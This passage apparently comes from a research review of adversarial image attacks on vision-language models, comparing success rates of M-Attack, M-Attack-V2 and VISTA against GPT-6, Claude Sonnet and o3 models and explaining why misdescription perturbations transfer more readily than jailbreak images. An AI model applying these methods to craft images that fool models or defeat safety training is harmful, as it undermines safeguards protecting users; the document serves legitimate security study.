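Newer models aren't consistently harder to fool. M-Attack does much worse on the GPT-6 models than on GPT-5, but much better on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Sonnet 4.6. The first three rows and the last three come from different studies, which used different target pictures and judges, so only large differences between the two groups are informative. Each figure is based on 100 image pairs, and the results for the GPT-6 models vary by about ten points between experiments in the same paper.

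VISTA has an advantage only on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Removing its information about important regions cut the success rate there from 70 to 19 per cent for the version that queries the target. M-Attack-V2 outperforms M-Attack on all three of its targets, but it also uses more computation. It does better after 100 steps than M-Attack does after 500, but it uses ten crops per step, for a total of 1,000 crops compared with M-Attack's 500. Adding two other kinds of encoder to its CLIP models raised the success rate to 73 per cent on GPT-6 Astra and 75 per cent on GPT-6.1 Sol.

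Smaller perturbation budgets greatly reduce success on the strongest targets. Against the GPT-6 models, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 44 to 51 per cent of the images at 8/255, and no attack exceeded 20 per cent at 4/255. The ability to reason about images gave less protection. M-Attack-V2 succeeded 98 per cent of the time against o3, an OpenAI model with this ability. Sometimes o3 noticed suspicious artefacts but still described the target image.

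### Why the two goals transfer differently

To cause a misdescription, the perturbation must make the vision encoder represent different content, which the language model then describes as usual. Any useful encoder must distinguish a dog from a plate of food, so separately trained encoders probably share many of the features involved. A jailbreak image, by contrast, must make the language model act against its safety training across many different requests. The image doesn't need to depict anything, so the search can find a signal that works only through one particular encoder and projector.

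The attacks differ in other ways too. M-Attack crafts a separate perturbation for each picture and matches features using only encoders, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues crafted one image for all requests and optimised it through the whole model. Gupta and colleagues list several such differences between their attacks and visual attacks that do transfer, and say it is unclear which one is decisive. Crafting images for both goals on the same models, with the same budget and one image per request, would help to separate the effects of these differences.

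More recent work also shows that jailbreak images can transfer, despite the failures reported in 2024. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) reports that images crafted with an open model jailbreak the proprietary Gemini 3.1 Pro. Similarity between models still matters. In *Mosaic* (2026), jailbreaks that combined images and text were much more successful when the substitute and the target belonged to the same model family. Someone attacking a proprietary model usually has no open model from its family to use as a substitute.
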